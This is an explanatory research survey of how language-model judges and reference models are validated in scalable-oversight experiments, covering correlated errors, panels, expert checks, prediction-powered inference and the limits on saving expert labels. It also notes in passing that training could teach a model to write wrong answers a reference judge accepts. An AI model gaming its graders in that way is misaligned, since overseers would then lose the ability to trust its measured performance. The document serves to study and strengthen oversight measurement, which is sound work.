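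Tempting wrong options could also explain shared errors. If most people who miss a question choose B, two models can both choose B without having anything special in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this with 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, it used the other 36 to estimate how likely models in general are to choose each wrong option. The pairs still shared more errors than expected, by about 14% of the largest possible excess. The correction probably also removes some of the effect of incorrect answer keys, since most good models would choose the same "wrong" option on those questions. It doesn't account for some questions being harder for both models, because the expected rate of joint failure depends only on each model's overall error rate.

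Tieman and Markou also criticise CAPA for counting agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones. For someone choosing a reference, this is a fair objection, because they mainly need to know what happens when the models fail. Goel and colleagues did check whether question difficulty explains their trend, and found only slightly more similarity on harder questions.

Models sometimes share a pattern of answers that is unrelated to the content of the questions. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that the largest pattern across 24 models, after overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. The preference stayed with the letters when Ali rotated the options, and the pattern depended on one very small model. Rotating the options is easy, so there is little reason to leave this bias in. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found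 that GPT models and two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong options on graduate-level science questions more often than a shuffled baseline would predict. This was an exploratory check on 46 questions, though, and flawed questions could explain the result.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) has the best control for ambiguity, using datasets with 100 human labels per item. In the main dataset, nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority was right 72% of the time. Kohli also simulated independent judges with the same error patterns as the models at each level of human disagreement, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. Human disagreement explained only 7% of this gap, or 14% when it was divided into finer levels. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with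 fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

So ambiguity that people notice is not the main cause of shared errors, at least on this task. Models could still find some items hard that people find easy, but those mistakes also count as shared errors when an experiment uses one model to score another. I'd treat shared errors as well established, but the size of the correlation between frontier models' errors as uncertain, because nobody has rechecked the labels behind it.

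### Does a panel of judges help?

Suppose three judges are each wrong on 10% of yes/no items. If their errors are independent, a majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

Now suppose half of each judge's errors are common to all three. The panel is wrong on those 5% of items. On the other 95%, each judge errs independently with probability 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, so the majority is wrong on about another 0.8% of all items. The panel's total error rate is about 5.8%.

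A stricter rule is to trust the panel only when all three judges agree:

| | Independent errors | Half of errors in common |
|---|---|---|
| Majority wrong | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Items on which all three agree | 73% | 86% |
| Wrong among those items | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| Bad answers missed if rejection must be unanimous | 27% | 19% |

A unanimous answer is almost certainly correct if the models' errors are independent. But if the models share errors, with a correlation of about 0.47, unanimous answers are no more reliable than majority answers, and researchers who require unanimity lose 14% of their items. Hossain and colleagues measured correlations in this range for frontier judges.

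The last row assumes that judges are equally likely to err on good and bad answers. It shows the drawback of the unanimity rule that Mahmoud and colleagues used, which lets a bad answer through if even one judge accepts it.

A common way to summarise the loss is the effective number of votes. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

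Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1.8. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and they were right 90.9% of the time when unanimous. The formula doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

Panels rarely beat their best member by much. Kohli's panel scored 72.0% on the main dataset, against 71.8% for the best judge, and did worse than the best judge on two others (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%). *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives 84.3% for a majority vote of 15 models and 90.5% for the best one, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch found no case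 in which combined verdicts were significantly better than those of the most accurate judge.

Asking one model several times helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (July 2026) took one, three and five votes from a small Qwen3 model on deliberately misleading pairs of answers. Accuracy was 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2%, respectively. This is an odd example of a lost gain, though, because the model did worse than chance, so five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. The stronger evidence comes from all their juries of repeated votes, where predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 8 to 9 points, while predictions that used the measured correlation were off by less than one. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than independence predicts.

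A panel is still useful because it usually does better than its average member, which matters when nobody knows which judge is best, and because it limits the influence of one model's quirks. Adding weaker judges for variety may not improve it. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five small open ones, the effective number of votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

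### Swapping the reference

Rescoring the same results with a reference from another developer is a cheaper check than using a panel. If protocol A beats protocol B under a GPT reference but loses under a Claude reference, the ranking depends on the reference, and at least one of the two references is misleading, though the swap doesn't show which. Yang, Hou and Yang point out that a score can change because the new judge is more capable, because it has different biases, or because the software reads its output differently. In their tests, a different model performed best on each of the three datasets of paired answers.

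Swapping the reference model is most useful for detecting favouritism. If the overseer or the overseen model comes from the same developer as the reference, a second reference from another developer can show how much of the score depends on that shared origin.

A score that stays the same when the reference changes is harder to interpret, because the references may share mistakes. Suppose an overseer is right on 70% of yes/no items. Two references from different developers are each wrong on 10% of the items. Both are wrong on the same 8%, and each is wrong alone on another 2%. The overseer makes all of the shared mistakes but none of those made by only one reference. Each reference then gives it a score of 1 − 0.10 − 0.30 + 2 × 0.08, or 76%. The references agree with each other on 96% of items, but both scores are six percentage points too high.

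Because the correlations are similar within and between developers, switching to another developer's model as the reference may leave most of the errors in place. A model with a different design may not help either, since the language models repeated almost all of Jev's confident mistakes. A better second reference would get its answers in another way, such as running code or looking up a recorded outcome. If a task can only be settled by judgment, the researchers need labels from people who can tell when all the models are wrong.

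## How is a reference model checked against human experts?

Experts rarely have time to grade a whole experiment, so researchers have them label a sample and compare the reference model's verdicts with theirs. A sound check takes five steps:

1. Draw the sample from the experiment itself. If the experiment scores long answers from late in training, the experts need to grade those answers, which did not happen in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues.
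2. Have several experts label each item separately, without seeing the reference model's verdict, the name of the model that wrote the answer or each other's labels. An expert who has just read a confident verdict may go along with it, which inflates agreement.
3. Measure how often the experts agree with each other. If two experts agree on only 75% of items, a reference model that agrees with each of them on 75% is doing as well as another expert would.
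4. Measure how often the reference model agrees with the experts, on the same items and with the same statistic.
5. Report an interval for every figure.

For an agreement rate $\hat{p}$ measured on $n$ items, the usual 95% interval is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

With 90% agreement on 100 items, the square root is 0.03 and the margin is about 6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. The formula assumes that the items are independent, but a judge that misunderstands a question will probably misjudge several answers to it. Researchers therefore learn less from 100 answers to ten questions than from 100 answers to 100 different questions.

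Step 4 is easy to get wrong because a majority vote of experts is steadier than any single expert. In *ReviewMap* (Na and Kim, 2026), one of the researchers and four graduate students sorted 470 comments from peer reviews of machine-learning papers, without seeing any model's labels or each other's. Most comments either assess whether a paper meets its claims and the field's standards or judge how valuable the work is. The average kappa between pairs of people was 0.56. A panel of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.69 against the most common human label, which makes it look clearly better than a person. Against the five people individually, the panel averaged 0.59, about the same as a person.

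### Why a high average can mislead

The same panel matched the most common human label on 91.5% of comments, but a program that put every comment in the largest category would have scored 86%.

An average can also hide a group of items on which the model is unreliable. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models grade answers that are either right or wrong. They took 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used chatbot test, and worked with business and finance experts to write 160 more, each of which took about an hour. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each of the 1,200 answers, counting any answer with a mistake as wrong.

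Five of the six models then acted as judges. In one test, a judge saw a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question and had to pick the better one. It did this with no reference answer, with a reference answer it had written itself, and with one that a person had written or corrected. The table gives GPT-4o's kappa with the analysts, split by whether GPT-4o had answered the question correctly itself:

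| Reference answer | GPT-4o had answered correctly | GPT-4o had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o's own | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| A person's | 0.86 | 0.80 |

When GPT-4o graded with its own reference answers, its overall kappa was 0.64, but this fell from 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly to 0.14 on those it had got wrong. For the questions it had got wrong, using its own answer may have been worse than using none, though the intervals overlap. With a person's answer, it graded those questions almost as well as usual.

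In oversight experiments, a reference model's agreement with experts on easy questions is little evidence of its agreement on hard ones. Suppose the model agrees with experts on 95% of answers to questions it can answer itself, and on 60% of answers to questions it can't. Its overall agreement would be 91.5% in a check where it can answer nine questions out of ten, but 77.5% in an experiment where it can answer only half. To identify the questions it can't answer, researchers can have the model answer the sampled questions itself and ask the experts to grade those answers too. There may be too few such questions to measure agreement precisely. If there are only 15 in a sample of 100, and the model agrees with the experts on 12 of them, the agreement rate is 80% with a margin of error of about 20 points.

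Model-written reference answers can often be wrong. MT-Bench comes with reference answers from GPT-4, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 they checked were incorrect or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 because of an arithmetic error.

Their abstract reports that a weaker judge with better reference answers agreed with people more than a stronger judge with model-written ones. This was true when judges graded one answer at a time, where Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with human reference answers and GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its own. When judges chose between two answers, GPT-4o had the higher kappa, 0.64 against 0.56. Good reference answers can therefore sometimes make up for a weaker judge, and in both tests they improved every judge's overall agreement with people.

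Some of that improvement could be shared error, because the analysts could see the same human-written solutions when they marked the answers. This is a small worry, since each new solution had at least two checks.

Experts may be able to verify a model's answers instead of writing their own. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its human-verified answers worked about as well as human-written ones when used as references (0.61 against 0.69, not a statistically significant difference). Verifying an answer should usually be quicker than writing one, so experts could cover more questions in the same time.

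### Judges that overrule the answer key

A correct reference answer only helps if the judge grades by it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, January 2026) tested this with thirteen judges and four sets of factual questions by replacing the correct reference answer with a wrong one. On a question about the best goalkeeper, the wrong reference could be someone who has never played football. The judge then graded one answer that matched the wrong reference and one that matched the original. Under its instructions, it should have accepted the first and rejected the second.

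When the reference answers to science questions were replaced with randomly chosen ones, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, and across the judges the drop was steepest on answers that matched the new reference. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop from 49 points to 34, while asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66. The drop nearly disappeared when the replacement was an answer the judge had given itself, so the judges could follow the instructions but tended to rely on what they had learned in training.

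Newer models did much better. On the same questions, GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Qwen-3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, but the version that reasons before answering fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%. The problem is therefore probably smaller for current frontier models, although the study included none newer than GPT-5.

Random replacement answers also exaggerate the practical risk, since a model is arguably right to overrule an absurd answer key. A more realistic case is a model that is given the right answer to a question it would get wrong. Krumdick and colleagues tested that case and found that GPT-4o mostly followed the human-written answers (kappa of 0.80). A team can test its own reference model by swapping the reference answers to a few dozen questions and counting how often the model's verdicts change to match.

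### Order and level

Some conclusions, such as that one protocol produces better answers than another, only require the reference model to rank answers correctly. Others, such as that a model's answers are good enough to use, depend on how high the reference model's scores are.

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a judge can do fairly well on the first and badly on the second. FUSE measures how much a language model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Its main judge, GPT-4o-mini, gives conversations a "defence" score from 0 to 100 for how well the model resisted repeated attempts to extract dangerous content. It also gives single answers a "harm" score for how usable their dangerous content is. Three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 items of each kind without seeing the judge's scores or the models' names.

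| | Defence | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation among the experts | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Intraclass correlation between judge and experts | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Rank correlation between judge and experts (95% interval) | 0.78 (0.62 to 0.88) | 0.63 (0.38 to 0.79) |
| Experts' average score | 58.7 | 42.0 |
| Judge's average score | 82.5 | 60.4 |

Unlike the rank correlation, the intraclass correlation falls when one rater consistently scores higher than another. The judge ranked the items much as the experts did, but its scores were 23.8 points higher for defence and 18.4 points higher for harm. Even the most generous expert averaged almost 20 points less than the judge on defence. Because a high defence score is good and a high harm score is bad, the judge was too positive about defence and too negative about harm.

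Subtracting 23.8 points from every defence score wouldn't fix this. The judge's scores were too high by an average of 17 points on conversations it labelled safe, 31 on borderline ones and 40 on unsafe ones. After the subtraction, the safe conversations would score about 7 points too low and the unsafe ones about 16 points too high.

A judge also distorts comparisons if it overscores weak answers more than strong ones. Suppose experts would give a weak supervisor's answers 20 points, its student's 50 and the ceiling model's 80, so that the student recovers half of the gap. If the judge adds 40, 31 and 17 points, the scores become 60, 81 and 97. The order is still correct, but the student's improvement over the supervisor shrinks from 30 points to 21, while the performance gap recovered rises from 50% to 57%.

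Jin and colleagues therefore use their judge only to rank models. The expert check gives limited support even for ranking. It compared individual items, which vary widely, whereas the twelve models' average harm scores all lie within 8.6 points of each other. GPT-4o-mini scored GPT models' answers 7.9 points higher than five judges from other model families did on average. For other developers' models, the difference was only 1.4 to 2.6 points. The extra five or six points could move a GPT model across more than half of the 8.6-point range.

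GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and a frontier judge's scores might be closer to the experts' on average. Researchers can only find out by reporting the average difference as well as the correlation.

### Which items should the experts label?

One tempting way to save expert time is to send the experts only the items on which models disagree. Na and Kim provide some support for this. Besides the frontier panel, they tested a panel of three open-weight models, and both panels were far more reliable when their members agreed:

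| Panel | Members unanimous | Members split |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 95.8% of 401 comments | 56.5% of 69 comments |
| Frontier | 94.7% of 430 comments | 57.5% of 40 comments |

The percentages measure agreement with the most common human label. Mismatches with people are clearly more likely when a panel splits, but unanimous items are so much more common that they still contain 17 of the open-weight panel's 47 mismatches and 23 of the frontier panel's 40. Experts who reviewed only the comments that split the frontier panel would have missed more than half of its mismatches.

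The same thing happens when researchers review only the items on which the overseer and the reference model disagree. Suppose the two give different yes/no verdicts on 200 of 1,000 items and make the same mistake on 100 of the 800 on which they agree. Reviewing all 200 disagreements would find none of these shared errors, while reviewing 100 randomly chosen items from the 800 should find about 12.

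Reviewing only the disagreements can even make the overseer's score less accurate. Suppose the experts side with the overseer on 60 of the 200:

| Method | Overseer's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference model | 80% |
| Experts review only the disagreements | 86% |
| True accuracy | 76% |

The experts' review of the disagreements can only raise the overseer's score, in this case from 80% to 86%, because the overseer was already counted as wrong on all of them. Any corrections that would lower the score would have to come from the 800 items on which the overseer and the reference model agreed.

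A sample of 100 agreed items gives only a rough estimate of those corrections. If 12 or 13 of them are shared errors, there are probably between 50 and 150 among the 800, which puts the overseer's true accuracy between about 71% and 81%. This range is wide, but it shows that 86% is too high.

In this design the experts review every disagreement but only one in eight agreements, so the researchers have to give each sampled agreement eight times the weight of a disagreement. They also have to adjust the weights if they take extra items from other groups, such as questions the reference model can't answer itself or answers from late in training. The experts should see the groups mixed together and unlabelled, because someone who knows that two models disagreed about an item may look harder for a mistake in it.

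### When more than one verdict is reasonable

Experts sometimes disagree with each other. In Na and Kim's study, 30 of the frontier panel's 40 mismatches were on comments about which the five people had disagreed, so counting all of these as the panel's errors would be harsh.

Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 13% of answers that had no majority for either "correct" or "incorrect". This gives cleaner labels, but the agreement figures then cover only the clearer cases. If the main experiment keeps the unclear cases, the reference model will be less reliable there than these figures suggest.

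Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that some items have no single correct label at all. Whether a comment is toxic, for instance, can depend on the cultural context. A rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable usually still has to choose one, so the recorded verdict doesn't show that the other was acceptable too. They compare this forced choice with asking raters to select every reasonable option, and describe the verdicts that researchers see as the product of three things:

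$$O = F\,(E\,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ gives the shares of raters who, after careful thought, would find only "accept" reasonable, only "reject" reasonable, or both. $E$ describes how lapses of attention change those answers, and $F$ describes how people choose when they have to pick one option. $O$ is the resulting share of each verdict.

Suppose 20% of experts find only "reject" reasonable, 80% find both verdicts reasonable, and nobody makes a slip. If those who find both reasonable choose "accept" three times out of four, 60% of the verdicts are "accept", so "accept" becomes the gold label. A reference model that rejects the answer then counts as wrong, although every expert considers "reject" reasonable. If the same experts chose "accept" only half of the time, 40% of the verdicts would be "accept" and the gold label would flip to "reject", even though no expert's view of which verdicts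 are reasonable had changed.

Scoring against a single gold label can affect which model a team chooses as its reference. Suppose 80 of 100 answers have one reasonable verdict and 20 have two. Judge A gets 8 of the clear answers wrong but matches the experts on 18 of the ambiguous ones. Judge B gets 2 of the clear answers wrong but matches the experts on 4 of the ambiguous ones. Against a single gold label, A scores 90 and B scores 82. If either reasonable verdict counts as correct on the ambiguous answers, A scores 92 and B scores 98.

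Guerdan and colleagues found a real case of this kind when they compared five commercial models as judges of toxic language. Standard validation selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for ambiguity.

If experts can accept several verdicts and tick both options whenever an item is difficult, every judge will look good. Researchers can guard against this by reporting agreement on the clear items separately. They should also score the overseer by the same rule as the reference model, or the overseer will lose points for verdicts that the experts consider reasonable.

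### Calibrating a judge to experts' reasoning

When a check finds low agreement, the model may lack the experts' criteria. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to supply them. Forum AI, which builds AI judges and so has an interest in the result, published the white paper in October 2026.

Senior experts first evaluate the same AI outputs and explain how they reached their verdicts. Forum AI turns the recurring patterns into written standards. Other experts then label examples by these standards without seeing each other's labels, and a senior expert settles any disagreements. Developers adjust the judge until it reproduces the labels, then test it on examples they have set aside. This test matters for any reference model because agreement with the expert labels used to tune its instructions doesn't show how it will do on new items.

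The first application was to AI answers about the news. Two experts sorted the sources cited in these answers into six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and flagged state-controlled outlets. Their agreement on the set-aside sources, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.83 for type and 0.69 for state control. Alpha corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does. Against the final expert labels, the judge's F1 scores were 0.81 for type and 0.97 for state control.

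Goldfarb and colleagues also compared their judge with two judges that had no expert standards. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex each wrote the rubric for one of these judges from a short task description. The expert-guided judge's agreement with the experts on detecting bad sources was 0.79 (kappa), compared with 0.03 for the Claude Code judge and 0.30 for the Codex judge.

The gap is large but hard to interpret. The experts' definitions of "bad" sources covered commercial, informal and state-controlled sources and those writing outside their competence. The coding agents never saw these definitions and had only one round of revision, without expert labels, while the expert-guided judge had the definitions and was repeatedly adjusted against roughly 230 labelled examples. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude in the abstract that encoding expert reasoning is something "prompt engineering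 alone cannot replace", but they did not test the obvious alternative of pasting the finished standards into an ordinary model's prompt. They call the comparison preliminary and plan to test the contribution of each part.

The judge was also much weaker on whole answers than on single sources. When it averaged the quality of all the sources in an answer, its ranking of the answers had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' (95% interval 0.26 to 0.48). The correlations for the other two judges were 0.14 and 0.16. An oversight experiment usually scores whole answers, so a team that validated its reference model only on individual sources would have been far too confident in it.

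## How many expert labels can a reference model save?

Researchers can use expert labels on a sample of items to correct the overseer's score as well as to check the reference model. The number of labels they need depends mainly on how much more accurate the reference model is than the overseer.

### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and they have had a correction for it since 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. For an overseer scored by a reference model, it is

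$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Here $\hat{\theta}$ is the estimate of the overseer's true accuracy, and $p$ is the measured score, the share of the overseer's verdicts that match the reference's. Sensitivity is the share of the overseer's correct verdicts that the reference marks as correct, and specificity is the share of the overseer's wrong verdicts that the reference marks as wrong.

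The measured score is made up of correct verdicts that the reference passes and wrong verdicts that it passes by mistake. If $\theta$ is the true accuracy, then

$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \theta)(1 - \text{specificity})$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives the correction.

An overseer with a true accuracy of 0.70 scores 0.80 against a reference that is wrong on 10% of yes/no items if the overseer shares all of the reference's errors. Out of 1,000 verdicts, 700 are correct and the reference marks all of them as correct, so sensitivity is 1. The other 300 are wrong, but the reference marks only 200 of them as wrong, so specificity is 0.667. The correction gives (0.80 + 0.667 − 1) / (1 + 0.667 − 1), which is 0.70.

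If the researchers had instead measured the two rates on a different overseer, whose errors were independent of the reference's, both rates would have been 0.9. The correction would then have given 0.875, the same overestimate as the simpler correction that assumes independent errors.

The same reference model's sensitivity and specificity can differ depending on whose verdicts it grades, so researchers have to measure them on a sample of each overseer's or protocol's own verdicts. If all the overseers judge the same yes/no questions, experts can label those questions once, and researchers can calculate each overseer's rates separately. If the protocols produce different answers, as when each one trains its own model, experts have to grade a new sample for each protocol.

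### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from 2023, estimates the average error directly instead of the two rates. Researchers take the reference's average mark on a large set of items, then add the average difference between the experts' marks and the reference's marks on the expert-labelled sample:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

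The mark $\tilde{s}$ is 1 if the reference counts the overseer's verdict as correct and 0 if not, and $s$ is the experts' mark for the same verdict. The first sum covers the $N$ items that only the reference has marked, and the second covers the $n$ items that the experts have marked too.

With the same overseer and 200 expert labels, the experts might overturn 20 of the reference's passes and none of its fails. The average difference is then −0.10, which lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.70. Another sample might contain 16 or 24 such items and give 0.72 or 0.68. The 95% margin is about 4 points. Without the reference, the margin would be about 6 points, and the experts would have to label about 470 items to bring it down to 4.

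The expert-labelled items must be a random sample because their average difference is used to estimate the average difference on all the other items. If an overseer scores 80% against the reference, and experts review only the disagreements and side with the overseer on 60 of 200, the formula adds 30 points and reports an accuracy of 110%. A sample of easy items would make the correction too small, because the reference is rarely wrong on them.

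A refined version of PPI gives the reference's marks less weight when they correlate weakly with the experts' marks. With the best possible weight, its estimate is never less precise than one based on the expert labels alone.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no method of this kind can save more than a certain number of expert labels. They assume that every item gets a right-or-wrong mark, that experts label a random sample, and that a judge model marks as many other items as the researchers like. The method must be unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average, and it may not model how the marks depend on the content of each item. Under these assumptions, the judge can stretch the expert labels by at most a factor of

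$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the experts' marks and the judge's. In other words, $\rho^2$ is the largest share of the expert labels that the judge can save. PPI with the best weight reaches this limit when the judge's labels are unlimited.

Their main theorem covers a judge whose marks are right at least half of the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are. For such a judge, $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so it can save at most half of the expert labels, however many items it marks.

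To prove this, Dorner and colleagues write $\rho^2$ in terms of the judge's accuracy, its specificity and the amount by which the evaluated model is more accurate. If the two accuracies are fixed, $\rho^2$ is largest when specificity is either 0 or 1. A specificity of 0 gives at most 1/9. With a specificity of 1, the judge's only mistakes are rejections of correct answers, and its highest values of $\rho^2$ come when it is exactly as accurate as the evaluated model. If both are right on a share $x$ of items, then

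$$\rho^2 = \frac{2x - 1}{2x}$$

which rises towards one half as $x$ approaches 1.

Suppose the judge and the evaluated model are each right on 900 of 1,000 items, and the judge never passes a wrong answer. It rejects the model's 100 wrong answers and, by mistake, 100 right ones, so a rejected answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. The judge's passes are still useful because they are always correct. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.44, so this judge can save at most 44% of the expert labels.

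A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge saves any expert labels. If the evaluated model is right on 90% of items and a judge passes a random 90% of its answers, the judge agrees with the experts 82% of the time and has no bias on average. But it saves no expert labels, because its marks contain no information about which answers are wrong.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the limit for real judges on the MMLU exam questions and the MT-Bench chatbot test. It stayed below a factor of two, even when GPT-4 judged the somewhat weaker Llama-3-70B, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B on MMLU. The judge's probabilities were more useful than its yes-or-no marks, and using them raised the limit slightly above two when Llama-3.1-405B judged Llama-3-70B. These models are now old, but the theorem depends only on whether the judge or the model it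 judges is more accurate, not on how capable they are.

### When does an oversight experiment escape the limit?

When a reference model scores an overseer, the overseer takes the place of the evaluated model and the reference takes the place of the judge. On yes/no items, the limit of one half applies if the reference is no more accurate than the overseer. Researchers usually choose a much stronger reference, which can save more. The table gives the largest possible saving if the two make independent errors:

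| Overseer's accuracy | Reference right on 90% of items | Reference right on 98% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% of expert labels | 91% of expert labels |
| 90% | 39% | 81% |
| 95% | 25% | 69% |

Shared errors hardly change the savings here, although they greatly affect the uncorrected score. If the 70% overseer shares all the errors of the 90% reference, the largest saving is 58% instead of 60%.

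Experts working alone would have to label about 320 items to measure the 70% overseer's accuracy to within 5 points. The 90% reference reduces this to about 130, and the 98% reference to about 30. In practice, 30 labels are too few, because a random sample of that size has a 55% chance of containing none of the reference's errors. The researchers would then make no correction and calculate a margin of error of zero.

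The table also shows that savings shrink as oversight improves. In the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 was right 90.4% of the time after reading the debates. A reference with 90% accuracy on the same items would meet the theorem's condition, so it would save at most half of the labels. Testing protocols that work well therefore requires either a better reference or more experts.

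Experiments that score the overseen model directly are more likely to meet the condition, because a developer who asks one frontier model to mark another's answers has no reason to expect the judge to be more accurate. The condition can also hold on hard questions when it doesn't hold overall. For example, a reference might be right on 95% of easy questions but only 60% of hard ones. An overseer who gets 70% of the hard questions right is then more accurate on them than the reference.

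A reference can escape the limit without being a more capable model if its task is easier. For example, Khan and colleagues' expert judge could read the whole story, while the ordinary judges saw only the debate. But Dorner and colleagues show, in a more general version of their theorem, that even a judge that makes a third as many errors as the evaluated model can save at most five-sixths of the labels with PPI.

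### When are expert labels alone better?

The sensitivity and specificity correction can be less precise than using only the expert labels. Lee and colleagues calculated that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% for the correction to improve precision when the true accuracy is 50%, about 87% when it is 70%, and about 93% when it is 90%. They tested seven judges on human votes between chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena. None met the requirement, although Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, even the small GPT-4.1-mini met it.

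For large random samples, their requirement is equivalent to $\rho^2$ being at least one half. Dorner's theorem therefore implies that this correction cannot beat using expert labels alone when the reference is no more accurate than the overseer. PPI may still save some labels in that case.

The older correction has an advantage when the expert-labelled sample and the main experiment differ in difficulty. Suppose the reference's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, and an overseer is right on half of the items in an expert-labelled pilot study. The reference's mistakes cancel out, so PPI finds an average difference of zero between the reference's and the experts' labels. In the main experiment the overseer is right on 70% of items, but scores 66% against the reference. PPI leaves this at 66%, while the older correction raises it to the correct 70%.

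This only works if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that answer length, style or the type of question could change them. Training could also lower specificity if a model learns to write wrong answers that the reference accepts, and rates from an earlier sample would then be misleading.

Very small samples make the correction unstable. Among 30 expert-labelled verdicts from the 70% overseer, about nine are wrong. If the reference catches six of the nine, the estimate is 0.70, but it falls to 0.64 if the reference catches five and rises to 0.74 if it catches seven. To reduce this instability, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the accuracy and the judge's error rates together in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, keeping the error rates within ranges calculated from the expert labels. This reduces random variation but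 adds some bias, so Dorner's limit, which covers unbiased methods, doesn't strictly apply.

However, the gains are modest. Shen and colleagues report a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than comparable methods, roughly the improvement they would get from a tenth more expert labels. When they grouped items by the judge's confidence and estimated each group separately, the reduction reached about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few expert labels.

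*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives rules of thumb from simulations. A judge is worth using with PPI if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. By Dorner's formula, those values correspond to saving at most 40% and 20% of the expert labels. Arawjo's software does not report statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, though that threshold is only loosely based on the simulations.

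Arawjo also warns against running significance tests on uncorrected scores, even when the judge agrees well with people. More model labels reduce the random variation in a score but leave its bias unchanged. With enough labels, a small difference in bias between two protocols will look statistically significant even if the protocols are equally good. For several common measures of agreement on numerical scores, these false positives were most likely when agreement was almost perfect.

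### Bias that more model labels cannot reveal

Without expert labels, researchers have one measured score and three unknowns: the overseer's accuracy and the reference's two rates. A score of 0.80 could come from an 80% overseer and a perfect reference, from the 70% overseer who shares the reference's errors, or from an 87.5% overseer whose errors are independent of the reference's. With more model labels, researchers can measure the 0.80 more precisely, but they still can't tell which explanation is right.

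Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that the same problem affects judges that compare two answers at a time. Many such judges prefer longer or more elaborate answers, and a common remedy is to estimate that preference from the comparisons and subtract it. The usual model for this says that the judge prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with log-odds

$$\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa$$

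where $\theta$ is an answer's quality, $x$ is 1 if it is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, $c$ is the judge's preference for elaborate answers, and $\kappa$ is its preference for whichever answer it sees first.

Suppose the log-odds that a judge prefers an elaborate answer to a terse one are 1, and the judge has no preference for the first answer. The elaborate answer might be better by 1 and the judge unbiased, the answers might be equally good and the judge biased by 1 towards elaborate answers, or the elaborate answer might be worse by 1 and the judge biased by 2. All three explanations predict the same verdicts. In general, the model's predictions stay the same if we add any amount to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtract that amount from the bias $c$.

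Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of comparisons by real judges, where every value of $c$ fitted the data equally well. Using 26 times as many comparisons didn't help identify $c$. Researchers can detect the preference for the first answer, however, by showing the same pair in both orders and checking whether the verdict changes.

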